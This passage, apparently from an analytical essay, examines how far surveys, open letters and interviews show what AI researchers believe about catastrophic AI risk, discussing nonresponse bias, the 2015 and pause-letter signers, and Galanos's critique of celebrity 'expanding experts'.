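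The questions about catastrophe have held up better. Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey had been asked two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction, and that all four had produced similar medians. That makes it unlikely that one badly worded question produced the result, but many people who have never thought about the matter could still have written down 5 percent because it is a convenient small number.

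Non-response is probably a bigger worry. Only about 15 percent of the people invited in 2023 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism from Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there might well have been more concerned about harms AI was already causing. Mitchell was invited but ignored the email, as she generally does when strangers ask her for more work. She suspected that non-response like hers could skew the results.

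Nonresponse could bias the survey, and busy people presumably ignored the January letter too. But Grace's team chose whom to ask, so it can compare the 15 percent who replied with the 85 percent who did not, by seniority or country for instance, and look for signs of bias. It also recorded the answers of researchers who thought the danger was zero. The letter had no way to record that opinion, since researchers could only sign it or not.

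Newer surveys have asked about things the letter did not mention. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability of such an event by 2050 at 62 percent. The panel is a different group from Grace's and was surveyed later, so the figures are not directly comparable. A signer who agreed in 2015 to avoid "potential pitfalls" could have been thinking of an event that kills 50 people or one that kills everybody.

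### What interviews with signers found

Nobody seems to have surveyed or interviewed the signers of the 2015 letter as a group. The closest study is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), in which two MIT computer science students contacted signers of the pause letter. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses, and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT because the MIT addresses were sure to work. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, some by questionnaire. They talked to 21 people.

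A large majority of these people did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Struckman and Kupiec gave no exact number, writing only that "a few" shared FLI's focus on existential risk. One of the few was James Koppel, who trained software engineers and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Others talked about disinformation, job losses, the power of a few large companies, or people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought that companies were doing bad engineering by releasing products they did not understand.

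Signatories wanted regulators and the public to pay attention, or wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Hardly any signed in the hope of getting a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but signed because he expected the famous names on the list to give it some public impact.

Moshe Vardi is the most useful case because he had also signed the January 2015 letter. He told Struckman that he "disagreed with almost every line" of the pause letter, but he signed it because he saw it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. His own worries were about phishing emails, political division and automation. If he could sign a letter he mostly rejected, his signature on the much milder 2015 letter is even weaker evidence of what he thought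 about superintelligence.

The study was coursework, and Struckman and Kupiec admitted to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they wrote to contributed nothing, and people deeply afraid of extinction may have been more or less willing than others to talk to two students. The shorter version in Communications of the ACM is more cautious, saying that "many", instead of a large majority, were not mainly concerned about existential risk.

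Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who infers beliefs from a list of names. The pause letter was demanding and alarming, so unworried people should have refused to sign it, and *b* in the formula should have been close to zero. If many of its early signers nevertheless did not share FLI's main fear, *b* was well above zero. It must then have been even higher for the January letter, which asked for nothing anyone feared.

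Somebody could still do a similar but better study of the 2015 signers. FLI has the full list, and a random sample of 400 would give percentages accurate to within about 5 points if everyone replied. Not everyone would, and many addresses from 2015 no longer work. Memory would be a harder problem, because someone like Bengio, who has changed his mind since, might remember being more worried in 2015 than he was.

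Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The AAAI's 2008–09 panel, which also had 25 members, had been sceptical of the same idea. The two groups were chosen differently, so the comparison does not measure a change of opinion. In the interviews, researchers at universities were more doubtful about explosive growth than those at the leading companies, a disagreement that a joint letter would have hidden.

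### Galanos on famous commentators

Some scholars have argued that experts had little part in the public debate. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) assembled a chronology of warnings about AI made between 2014 and 2018 by well-known scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs. Galanos called them "expanding experts", people with real expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos traced their statements through the press and looked for their influence in policy documents from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The article's strongest claim is that there was an "overall absence of experts in these debates". Galanos recommended that governments bring AI experts into policymaking.

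The printed list is a fair test of that claim, at least for one important event in the period. Of its 112 people, about 29 were senior academics or graduate students in computing, and about 20 others worked for AI and computing companies in jobs that probably involved AI. These nearly 50 people make up a little over 40 percent of the list, without counting anyone from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. The estimate is rough, because not every computer scientist works on AI and some job titles are vague. But the first 35 names alone, all from AI, make up 31 percent of the list. Hawking, Musk, Wozniak, Rees, Wilczek and Church, who best fit the description of expanding experts, make up about 5 percent.

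Experts did sign the letter, but they were much less visible in the coverage of it. Galanos studied press statements and policy documents, and in those the claim may well hold. A chronology of this kind can show who got attention better than it can show who held an opinion. If a policy paper follows a celebrity's warning, that alone does not prove that the warning influenced the paper. The experts' own reticence, which Russell had remarked on, may also partly explain why they were less visible.

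Galanos also wanted researchers to examine the networks between prestigious commentators and the institutes that study future risks. The letter supports that suggestion, because Hawking and Musk were both advising FLI when they signed.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos described Hawking and Musk as having "little to no AI programming knowledge". Galanos also distinguished between two groups of AI researchers. Those in symbolic AI, who program machines to reason with explicit rules and facts, remembered earlier collapses in funding and often criticised talk of existential risk. Specialists in neural networks had long avoided the label "AI" but later took it up again. Galanos says Hinton played a large part in that change, both as a scientist and as a commentator on existential risk. This division does not match the printed list very well. Selman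 and Henry Kautz, who both worked on logical reasoning and planning, signed alongside Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, though Selman's doubts about an intelligence explosion fit the pattern.

Hinton's later warnings are a problem for the 2019 argument, because critics cannot dismiss him as a physicist or a car maker and need some other reason to say he is wrong. Alexander had anticipated this in the comments under his 2015 post. One reader suggested that people who believe in powerful AI are more likely to become AI researchers, so their belief proves little. Alexander replied that he could accept this from someone who did not also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because a person who does both has ruled out trusting anyone. Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but anyone who takes that view cannot then cite the experts who are not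 worried.
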